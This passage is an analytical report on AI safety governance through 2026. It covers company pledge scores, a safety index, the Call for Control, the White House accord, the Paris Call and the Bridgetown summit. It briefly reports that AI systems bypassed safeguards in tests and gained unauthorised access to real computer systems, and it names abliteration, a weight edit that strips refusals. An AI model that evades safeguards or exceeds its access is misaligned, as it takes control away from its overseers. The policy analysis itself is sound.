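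The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.) A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, and apart from the pledge on public reporting, they had not promised to publish proof. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, overstates the companies' performance, because half of them made no audio or image models and passed automatically.

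The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, assesses nine companies on much more than their pledges. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. The overall score is an average on the American grade scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral last with 0.33, an F. Meta's grade had risen since the previous edition in winter 2025, and the grades of OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai (which signed at Seoul as Zhipu.ai) had fallen. The best grade on "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful AI, was a D+.

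The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and some of its reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, so another panel might well have given higher grades. The next table shows the index alongside the other two sets of scores for eleven companies. The three scales measure different things, so only the order within each column is worth comparing.

| Company | White House pledges (to end of 2024) | Published framework (2025) | Overall safety grade (July 2026) |
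|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 (C) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | 20% | 2.01 (C) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 (D+) |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | No framework | 0.88 (D-) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 (F) |
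| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | 0.33 (F) |

OpenAI and Anthropic take the first two places in every column, even though different researchers used different methods. Both had safety policies before the Seoul summit, so their lead is weak evidence of what signing achieved. Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments but scored 0.87 in the index, higher than xAI and Mistral, which did sign, so a signature alone is a poor guide to how a company behaves.

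### What governments did

Researchers have examined companies' promises far more closely than those of governments. Judging governments mostly means comparing each declaration with later events.

Governments did best on promises to produce research or hold meetings. They kept backing the scientific report begun at Bletchley Park, which was updated in November 2025 and followed by a new edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in February 2026. The network of safety institutes and the UN dialogue on AI governance both went ahead.

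Governments did worst on thresholds. Ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready for Paris, but the Paris statement included none. This failure matters more because, according to Stelling and colleagues, the companies never set thresholds that outsiders could test.

The record on testing is mixed. The institutes could test frontier models, but largely because particular companies gave them access. Companies had promised the British institute access at Bletchley Park, and the American institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it direct access to their models. Wang and colleagues found evidence of private information-sharing with the US government at only these two of the sixteen companies they studied.

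Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names soon after the Paris summit. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The new names fitted the change of tone in the summit declarations, but they did not necessarily break a promise, because the dangers that ministers had described at Seoul, weapons and loss of human oversight, are also security problems. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* even cites the renamed British institute's work as a sign that the United Kingdom may be willing to defend what the Bletchley summit began.

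### Did voluntary pledges lead to laws or delay them?

One view is that voluntary pledges help prepare for legislation, because companies can try out a practice and governments can learn what is feasible before legislators make it compulsory. The White House pledges were meant to last only until regulations on the same issues took effect. At the Paris summit, Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the AI company Silo AI, described voluntary commitments as a possible bridge between practice and legislation, but complained that they complicated developers' work (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*). Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that formal regulation would have to back them up (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

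The history of safety frameworks supports this view. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, the Seoul signatories all promised to have one, and the EU's code of practice and a Californian law now require large developers to have one. In California, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, and the leading developers were discussing a joint body to test models before release.

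The opposing view is that pledges give governments an excuse to wait. A minister can point to a signed document and say the problem is being dealt with, while the companies remain free to change their minds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting alternative in place. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) said that companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves and called for licences and legal liability.

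US federal policy fits this second account. On 30 September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies had signed another voluntary agreement at the White House, three years after the first pledges there, and that the United States would stay with self-regulation. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that several developers agreed to ten more principles in early December, after a meeting with King Charles III.

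The timing rules out the strongest version of each view. The EU had negotiated its AI Act before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul commitments cannot have caused it, though they probably influenced the more detailed code that followed. Pledges are also not enough to block legislation, because California passed its law while many of the same companies were bound by the same promises. Congress and the California legislature made opposite choices when the pledges were the same, which suggests that the politics of each legislature mattered more than the pledges did.

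The evidence best supports the narrower claim that companies' voluntary practice shaped what the laws require. Legislators can therefore copy a weak practice along with a useful one. California requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish a justification, and the EU code requires a changelog. Zhu argues that a company can satisfy either duty with a general explanation that doesn't list the individual changes. Readers could not identify 60% of changes before the Californian law took effect in January 2026, and 67% afterwards. The comparison covers only eight revisions, so the rise means little, but there is no sign of improvement.

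It is much harder to establish whether pledges delayed any particular law. Nobody can observe what Congress would have done without them, and the current administration opposes regulation for its own reasons. It would help to know whether companies privately cited their pledges to legislators as a reason to drop or soften a bill. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' positions on legislation. Fuller lobbying records could show how often such positions changed a bill.

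## Who has called for an emergency summit, and what do they want from it?

No prominent group appears to have asked governments for an "emergency summit" in those words. Twelve members of the European Parliament came close in April 2023, when they asked for a summit on very powerful AI. So did the signatories of an open letter in March 2026, who wanted a special session of the UN General Assembly. Later that month The Elders, a group of former national leaders, published a declaration that was just as urgent but did not propose a meeting. The leaders who signed the Call for Control in September 2026 wanted a lasting institution that could call governments together when AI models reached certain levels of ability.

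Other campaigners want a particular rule, such as a ban on superintelligence, and care less about where governments negotiate it. Their request is harder to grant. A government can accept an invitation to a summit within days because attending commits it to very little, but accepting a rule means limiting what its own companies may build.

### Calls for a meeting

Twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act wrote a letter calling for a summit on controlling systems such as ChatGPT, according to Inquirer News' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control ‘very powerful’ AI* (2023). They thought AI was developing faster than expected, and asked US President Joe Biden and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to convene the summit. They also urged both democratic and "non-democratic" countries to think about how to govern very powerful AI and to show restraint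 in pursuing it.

The parliamentarians were partly responding to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published a few weeks earlier. In it, more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, demanded a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than OpenAI's latest. The parliamentarians distanced themselves from the institute's "more alarmist statements" but agreed that AI needed "significant political action". In effect, they asked governments to talk instead of demanding that companies stop work, which was much easier to accept. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters he was "delighted".

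About six and a half months later, the British government hosted the Bletchley Park summit. The United States, the EU and China all attended, so the parliamentarians got roughly the meeting they wanted, although with a different host and without any promise of restraint. The timing does not prove that their letter influenced the summit.

More than thirty people from think tanks, universities and civil society groups signed the open letter of 16 March 2026, according to the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026). The Club of Rome is a think tank best known for its 1972 book on the limits to economic growth. The signatories asked the United Nations for an emergency General Assembly session devoted entirely to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They feared that advanced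 AGI could rewrite its own code and develop objectives beyond human control.

They addressed the letter to the president of the General Assembly, the UN Secretary-General and the co-chairs of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. None of them can call a special session on their own, because the Secretary-General first needs a request from the Security Council or a majority of UN members. The letter could therefore succeed only if governments took it up. The Club of Rome used the word "emergency" in its headline, but the signatories asked for a special session, which UN procedure treats separately from an emergency special session.

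Their main argument was about timing. Jerome Glenn, who directs the Millennium Project, a network that studies the future, said the scientific panel would need a year to produce its first findings and that AI would have advanced by several generations by then. Governments did not need to wait for the panel to have an agreed account of the facts, because the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report had been published the month before. The call's main weakness is that the Club of Rome asked for "proper international oversight" without proposing a rule, an institution or a treaty for the session to adopt, so the session could have ended with nothing more than a resolution expressing concern.

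Eleven days later, The Elders published *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), with sixteen signatories. Five are members of the group and former presidents or prime ministers, including Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland. The others are mostly researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, also signed.

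The signatories prioritized peace and security, human rights and the rule of law, and the environment. They rejected the arguments that technology moves too fast to regulate, that companies will regulate themselves, and that competition between countries matters more than public safety. The only talks they asked for were "a more inclusive global dialogue", with an essential role for the UN. They named no host, date or event for bringing governments together. The UN's Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva less than four months later, already offered much of what they wanted.

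The signatories also wanted governments to broaden AI safety to cover AI's social, political and economic effects. This is a reasonable aim for regular talks but a poor fit for a short emergency summit, because military AI, disinformation and data centres' water use would each involve different ministries and raise different objections.

By September 2026, public appeals about AI commonly used the word "emergency". *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that on 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, the British science academy, signed a letter urging it to declare the pace of AI development an emergency. Almost 200 had signed within about a day. The academy can advise governments but cannot convene them. The campaign group PauseAI UK held an "emergency protest" outside Downing Street the same day the letter was signed.

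### The Call for Control

The Call for Control also came together quickly. In September, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly warned about the speed of AI development. The following week, in the middle of the month, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products, the government would have stepped in. He was already in close contact with other leaders, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call on 21 September, just before the UN's annual gathering of leaders.

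Its signatories called for immediate action because AI systems had recently bypassed safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and because leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace efforts to manage the risks. Besides mandatory testing, they wanted qualified outside evaluators to have enough access to assess a model, and countries in every region to have scientific expertise and evaluations they could trust.

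The list published by the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 names because both Stubb and his prime minister signed, as did von der Leyen. Leaders or foreign ministers signed for the other nineteen countries:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

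The Call remained open to other leaders, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries on 25 September.

Which countries did not sign matters more than the exact number that did. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed a day after the launch. The companies behind the Frontier AI Safety Commitments come from six countries, and only two of those, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, were among the first signatories. Although Britain had not signed, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's G20 presidency. France later hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call.

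Norwegian academics criticised the Call within a week. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, described it as a promise to want to make rules, with no treaty, obligation or sanctions behind it (Eriksen 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, said Støre's signature would not control what an American company develops, but accepted that such appeals may have some long-term value. Støre acknowledged that the United States and China would have to be involved.

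Langford is right about the law. Goodwin's point is true of the signature alone, but several signatories lead governments with large markets and could require independent testing before a model is sold there. They did not promise to do so. Aguirre, responding for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls that week for coordination but thought the situation required practical solutions.

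### How a capability trigger could work

The most original part of the Call is its proposal for when governments should meet. Its signatories want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a defined level of ability in an AI model, such as being able to break into a well-defended computer network without human help. Governments would therefore meet when tests showed that a model had reached such a level, rather than on a fixed schedule or after a disaster.

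Stubb went somewhat further than the text he signed. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), he encouraged UN members to take action to create such bodies, while the Call only asks them to "explore" the idea. The Norwegian news agency NTB described the trigger differently. In its summary, which Eriksen's article reproduces, the institution would summon states that cross agreed limits. In the Call's English text, a model's abilities trigger the meeting, even if no state has done anything wrong.

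The institution would first have to decide what counts as a threshold. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that no universally accepted definition exists. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a capability threshold to link what a model can do to the safeguards it then needs. The Call's signatories would instead use a threshold to trigger a meeting. They did not propose any thresholds, and the plan that ministers made at Seoul had not produced any they could use. Companies' own frameworks could provide a starting point, though the institution would have to make many of their thresholds more precise.

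Even a precise threshold can produce disputed results. Suppose the institution's threshold is breaking into a simulated company network in at least half of 20 attempts. A developer tests its new model and reports 12 successes. The institution's evaluators repeat the test and count 9. This could happen without either side making a mistake, because a model with a true success rate of 50% would score between 6 and 14 about 96% of the time.

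More attempts would narrow that range but take longer. The institution could also treat any result close to the threshold as a crossing. That seems sensible if the only consequence is a meeting, because a missed crossing could leave governments unaware of a dangerous model, while a needless meeting wastes a few days of officials' time. The balance would change if a crossing also stopped a company from releasing its model, because a false alarm would then be expensive and the company would have good reason to dispute it.

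The institution would also need to learn in time that a model had crossed the threshold. The Call provides for shared reporting of serious safety incidents, but a model can cross a threshold in a laboratory without causing an incident. Its signatories also want mandatory testing before deployment, which might come too late if a company uses a model internally for months before selling it. For the trigger to work, companies would need a separate duty to report test results, starting during development.

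The text would make the institution "able" to convene states but would not require it to. If its members had to approve each meeting by consensus, a government whose company had built the model could block the discussion. With an automatic trigger, that government could refuse to attend but could not stop the others from meeting. However, a badly chosen threshold might trigger meetings every few weeks, and leaders would soon send junior officials in their place.

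The best models might already have passed some thresholds. The signatories describe AI systems that have gained unauthorised access to real-world computers, so a threshold for that ability could trigger a meeting on the institution's first day. Such a meeting could still be useful, since governments may well need to discuss a danger that already exists. But to give early warning, the institution would have to set thresholds at several levels, with the lowest below the level that worries governments most.

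The signatories did not specify what governments would do once they met. Governments could agree in advance that evaluators would circulate their findings before the meeting, or that the developer would delay release until it ended. Without an agreement like this, the trigger would settle when to meet, but delegations would still have to negotiate everything else.

The largest obstacle is American opposition. Two days after the Call appeared, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could...*). An institution could still meet without the United States, but it would struggle to verify the results of American developers who did not want to cooperate.

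### Calls for a rule

Three nonprofit groups, including CeSIA, organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They want governments to agree on uses and behaviours of AI to forbid everywhere. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who later signed The Elders' declaration, announced the call at the UN on 22 September 2025. More than 200 people joined the call at first, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the physics Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* also lists Bengio.

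The signatories want an international agreement "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. They suggested possible prohibitions, such as bans on using AI to design biological weapons or carry out mass surveillance, but left the choice to governments. They were more definite that the agreement should include a clear list of prohibitions, ways to verify compliance, and an independent body to oversee it. Summits and working groups were only a means of reaching that agreement, as Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* reported.

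The headline is unkind but identifies a real weakness, because the organisers left open the content of the prohibitions, which is what governments disagree about most. A fixed list, though, might have driven away many of their signatories before negotiations began. *Gizmodo* mentions one narrow prohibition that governments have already managed, an American commitment under Biden not to let AI control nuclear weapons. A single prohibition of this kind would be a more realistic subject for an emergency summit than a complete list.

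By early December 2026, governments had announced no agreement that met the organisers' demand. The Paris Call came closest in time, but it lacks the enforcement they wanted. With less than four weeks left, governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. Setting one was still useful because it lets outsiders check whether governments met the demand, which they can't do with the Call for Control's request to "explore" an institution.

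A ban on superintelligence, which usually means AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, would go much further. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should prohibit it now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Miotti wants the prohibition in place before the danger appears, while under the Call for Control governments would meet to decide on a response after a model had crossed a threshold.

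Miotti's approach is better if AI can go from worryingly capable to uncontrollable faster than governments can negotiate. But nobody can test directly for a system that does not exist yet, so regulators would have to restrict something they can observe today, such as the computing power used in training or particular kinds of research. A limit strict enough to be safe would probably stop some harmless work too. The Call's trigger requires less of governments at the start, but it works only if crossing a threshold leaves them enough time to meet, agree and act.

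### The calls compared

The table lists what each group wanted governments to do and, separately, when it wanted them to do it. The entries for the two letters are based on published accounts of their demands.

| Call | Signatories | Who should convene | What prompts action | What governments should adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentarians' letter (April 2023) | 12 members of the European Parliament | Biden and von der Leyen | AI developing faster than expected | Ways to control very powerful AI |
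| Open letter on AGI (16 March 2026) | More than 30 experts | The UN, through a special session of the General Assembly | The approach of AGI | International oversight, in no particular form |
| The Elders' declaration (27 March 2026) | 16 former leaders, researchers and others | Nobody; no special meeting requested | Harms already visible and a growing gap in governance | Regulation in the public interest |
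| Call for Control (21 September 2026) | 22 leaders and ministers | A possible new international institution | A model crossing a capability threshold | Mandatory testing, common standards and shared incident reports |
| AI Red Lines (22 September 2025) | More than 200 public figures and experts | Governments, by whatever route they choose | A deadline at the end of 2026 | Enforceable prohibitions |
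| Miotti's article (23 September 2026) | One author | No particular convenor | The danger of waiting for another warning | A ban on superintelligence |

None of these calls appears to demand lobbying disclosure. The Elders' declaration and the Call for Control never mention lobbying. Lobbying is also absent from the Club of Rome's announcement, the Reuters account of the parliamentarians' letter, and the central demands of the Red Lines campaign.

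The omission leaves governments poorly placed to judge the advice they receive, though it is understandable, since people who fear losing control of AI are likely to ask for safety measures first. The Call's signatories cite executives' warnings as a reason to act, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI repeated such warnings to the Security Council. Those statements are public, but without disclosure the public cannot compare them with what the companies ask for when officials draft the resulting rules. The Call asks governments to "strengthen transparency", which is broad enough for negotiators to include lobbying, but its only example is reporting safety incidents.

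## What did governments agree outside the summit series in 2026?

Between June and December 2026, governments discussed AI with each other or with companies at eight other notable meetings. The main text that several governments signed was the Paris Call of 9 November. The other meetings mostly produced speeches, proposals from the hosts or voluntary commitments by companies. American officials took part in many of the talks but continued to reject global rules. Chinese officials spoke in favour of international cooperation. Neither country had signed the Paris Call when the first lists of signatories came out.

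### Evian, Geneva and Shanghai

The G7 met first, at Evian in France in June. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. Their leaders hold a summit every year, so nobody had to call this one at short notice. In November the signatories of the Paris Call named "the G7 Evian AI meeting" among the efforts they were building on. The list of signatories that Government.nl published on 10 November includes Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not Germany, Italy or the United States.

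In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The General Assembly had arranged it eleven months earlier and opened it to every UN member. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening session, lists the heads of the ITU and of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, among the leaders of a joint secretariat. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and its co-chairs summarize what participants said. Rebecca Finlay helped lead the discussions on safe and secure AI. Two months later, in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) argued that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already existed, which would mean that governments mainly lacked agreement to follow it.

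The resolution that set up the Dialogue also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members do not represent their governments, and they summarise the evidence without recommending policies. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel resembles the group that writes the International AI Safety Report, but it answers to the whole UN membership, so its findings may be harder for countries outside the summit series to dismiss.

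On 22 November the panel published a brief on building AI capacity. allAfrica reported that the panel's members saw value in countries testing AI systems in their own languages, because models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages from Africa and the Caribbean. A government may therefore learn little from an English safety test about how a model will behave with its own citizens.

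China holds its World AI Conference in Shanghai every July. At the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which would give China a forum of its own alongside the UN and the Western-led groups. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff compared the meetings held in summer 2026 and found a widening divide between the United States and China.

### The Security Council, 23 September

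France convened the Security Council's meeting on AI during its month in the Council's rotating presidency. It chose the week when national leaders come to New York for the General Assembly, so few of them had to make a special trip. During that week, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to UN News' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

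The Council first discussed AI in July 2023. This time, the chief executives of rival AI companies asked it for controls on their own products. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse. Amodei's support does not prove that these rules are good, because large companies sometimes support rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, though his own company would be among the first to face them.

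The American government rejected the idea. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development", and he ruled out new global governance on the same grounds. He also told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in the technology's benefits. Kratsios did not deny that AI was dangerous, but he argued that the danger did not justify stopping or constraining a technology from which other countries stood to gain. This objection is weaker than it first appears, because the common testing standards Amodei had asked for would not necessarily stop development. However, they would probably require some international arrangement for setting and updating them, which Kratsios had ruled out.

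China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, objected to small groups of countries making rules for everyone else. He said that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and warned against forming "a petty us-vs.-them clique" and forcing others to take sides. He accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony", and asked countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. That policy would help the several Chinese companies that release such models win users abroad, and would also help poorer countries that cannot train a large model themselves. Fu's objection to rule-making by small groups could also apply to an emergency summit with a short guest list.

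The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, went furthest in accepting the companies' warnings. He said the companies were telling governments that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them", and that "they are right". The United Kingdom wanted a single set of global standards and planned to pursue them as G20 chair in 2027.

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to atomic power, which the world also had to regulate to benefit from it. The comparison supports international inspection, but AI is harder to inspect because a company can copy a trained model onto ordinary storage devices, whereas nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and large industrial plants. France had nevertheless stayed out of the Call for Control two days earlier, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported. France's actions that autumn suggest it preferred to lead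 its own initiative.

Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, asked the Council not to let "the cost of today's hesitation" become a catastrophe. Guterres, quoted in the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026), warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", in which companies and countries might each cut safety work to keep up with the others.

The Council appears to have adopted no resolution. Any binding text would have required the United States and China not to use their vetoes, and their speeches made that unlikely. Puel (2026), in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, presented the episode as unprecedented, which is fair as a description of who spoke. It achieved little as a decision-making meeting, although the Paris signatories later cited it as part of the groundwork for their own text.

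### The White House accord, 29 September

Six days after the Council met, President Donald Trump gathered the heads of leading technology companies and House Speaker Mike Johnson at the White House. The meeting produced the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump signed along with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. No other government took part. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, did not sign it.

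The accord has four voluntary steps, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Each company will introduce "robust internal controls" and hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work. It will also set up a board committee to consider the internal and external auditors' reports.

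Companies already check their financial accounts this way, and the method has a similar limit here. Suppose a company requires two senior engineers to approve any experiment in which a model can reach the open internet. An auditor can examine the records and find that 3 of 200 experiments had only one approval. The board committee would then have to decide what to do. But if the company has no rule about such experiments, the auditor may have nothing to check, however dangerous the experiments are. The value of the audit therefore depends on whether somebody sets a minimum standard for the controls, and under this accord the companies write their own.

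Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves. He suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the work, and he planned to name someone to oversee it after consulting the industry. This oversight could give the accord more follow-up than the Seoul commitments had, as long as the committee is independent of the companies, but consulting them about who should oversee them is a poor start toward that independence.

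His reasons for relying on the companies were largely economic. He praised the executives for a technology that he said would bring "unbelievable growth", and Rugaber and colleagues note that investment in AI had sped up the economy and lifted the stock market. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. But the meeting was also a response to public fears about AI, and the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", so Washington was rejecting global rules more firmly than national ones.

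Amodei sounded less satisfied. He said at the White House that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Supporters of light regulation were happier. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the framework a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

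### What the Paris Call contains

Macron held his meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The public had little notice. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported three days earlier that he had invited AI practitioners, researchers and industrialists. The guests must have known for longer, because governments and companies could hardly have cleared a text of this length in three days.

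The text has three parts, on evaluation, responsibility and information sharing. The table lists its main provisions, based on the full English version from Government.nl.

| Who | Promise | Limit in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, researchers and developers | To establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | No deadline, and no body responsible for the work |
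| All signatories | To publish evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| All signatories | To ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards | Only standards that national authorities have set or recognised |
| Developers | To disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | No timetable or required level of detail |
| Developers | To support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | Only where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practice |
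| Developers | To have a way of shutting down a model, including during training and internal use | Only operations within the developer's control |
| Governments | To give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Only for concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |
| All signatories | To "recognize the value" of better reporting of serious incidents | No duty to report; the signatories will explore whether a new mechanism would help |

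The shutdown promise is probably the most useful. At Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within their own limits, but they did not promise to build a way to stop a model that was already running. The Paris text covers models that a company is still training or using only internally. A rule that applied only at release would miss any harm a model caused before then.

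This promise is limited because once a company has published a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own computers and the company can't switch it off. Developers acknowledged a related danger, that users remove a model's safeguards. One method, abliteration, alters the weights so that the model no longer refuses dangerous requests. But the signatories also wanted to preserve the benefits of open-weight models. They did not say which aim should take priority when the two conflict, perhaps because companies such as Mistral AI and Hugging Face depend on open models.

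The promise of "strict compliance" sounds firmer than it is. It adds nothing in countries whose authorities have set demanding standards, since companies must already obey them, or in countries that have no standards. It could matter where an authority endorses a voluntary standard without making it law, because a company that had signed would find it embarrassing to ignore the standard.

Governments made one clear promise of their own, to offer channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Outsiders can check whether a government has set up such a channel. Governments were vaguer about legal liability, recognising that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders, but not saying who that should be.

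Stanciuc notes in an account of the meeting that the signatories set no shared risk limits. Ministers left the same gap after Seoul. The common framework is supposed to focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control, so it could eventually include such limits. The signatories looked for technical help to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which works to make test methods and results comparable between countries.

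### Who signed the Paris Call?

Reports of the number of signatories differ because the list kept growing. Six governments signed on the day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists them along with ten companies and four civil society signatories. The Canadian government noted that the statement was still open and that the list would change. By the next day, the Dutch government's list also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

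| Date | Count given by | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Prime Minister of Canada | 6 | 10 |
| 10 November | Government.nl | 9 | 9 |
| 20 November | UN News | 17 | 10 |
| 23 November | Macron, as reported by allAfrica | 18 | 11 |

The counts of six and 17 governments are both right, but they apply to dates eleven days apart. The Dutch government wrote that all nine on its list had signed on 9 November, but Stanciuc counted six on the evening of the 10th, so the other three most likely joined after the first announcement. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, is on the Canadian list of companies but not the Dutch one, and neither government explained why. UN News did not name the eight states that joined between 10 and 20 November.

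The wording also differs slightly. In the Canadian version, the signatories call for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée and Dutch government versions add verification to that list. Ottawa probably published a slightly earlier draft. The addition is a small gain for those who wanted outside checks, although the rest of the text creates no system for carrying them out.

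Of the first six governments, only France had not already signed the Call for Control. The next three were more valuable additions because none was an original signatory of the Call. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, had refused to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025 because the statement lacked practical clarity. The new text is more practical, particularly on evaluation, which may explain the change.

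The US government did not sign the Paris Call. Among the leading American companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Call and the White House accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Call. Neither text covers all the leading American developers, so a government that wanted one set of promises from the whole industry would have to combine two documents with different duties or negotiate a new one.

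### Bridgetown, 23 November

The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety took place two weeks after the Paris meeting and was publicly announced about three weeks in advance. Barbados and the UN hosted it in person and online. The UN expected about 150 participants, but more than 250 took part, according to 谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua. Participants came from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society.

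The organisers expected ministers from Finland and Norway, a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts. Neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, was due to send its leader. The agenda left out military uses of AI. One roundtable dealt with access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, which matter to many developing countries as much as the behaviour of frontier models does.

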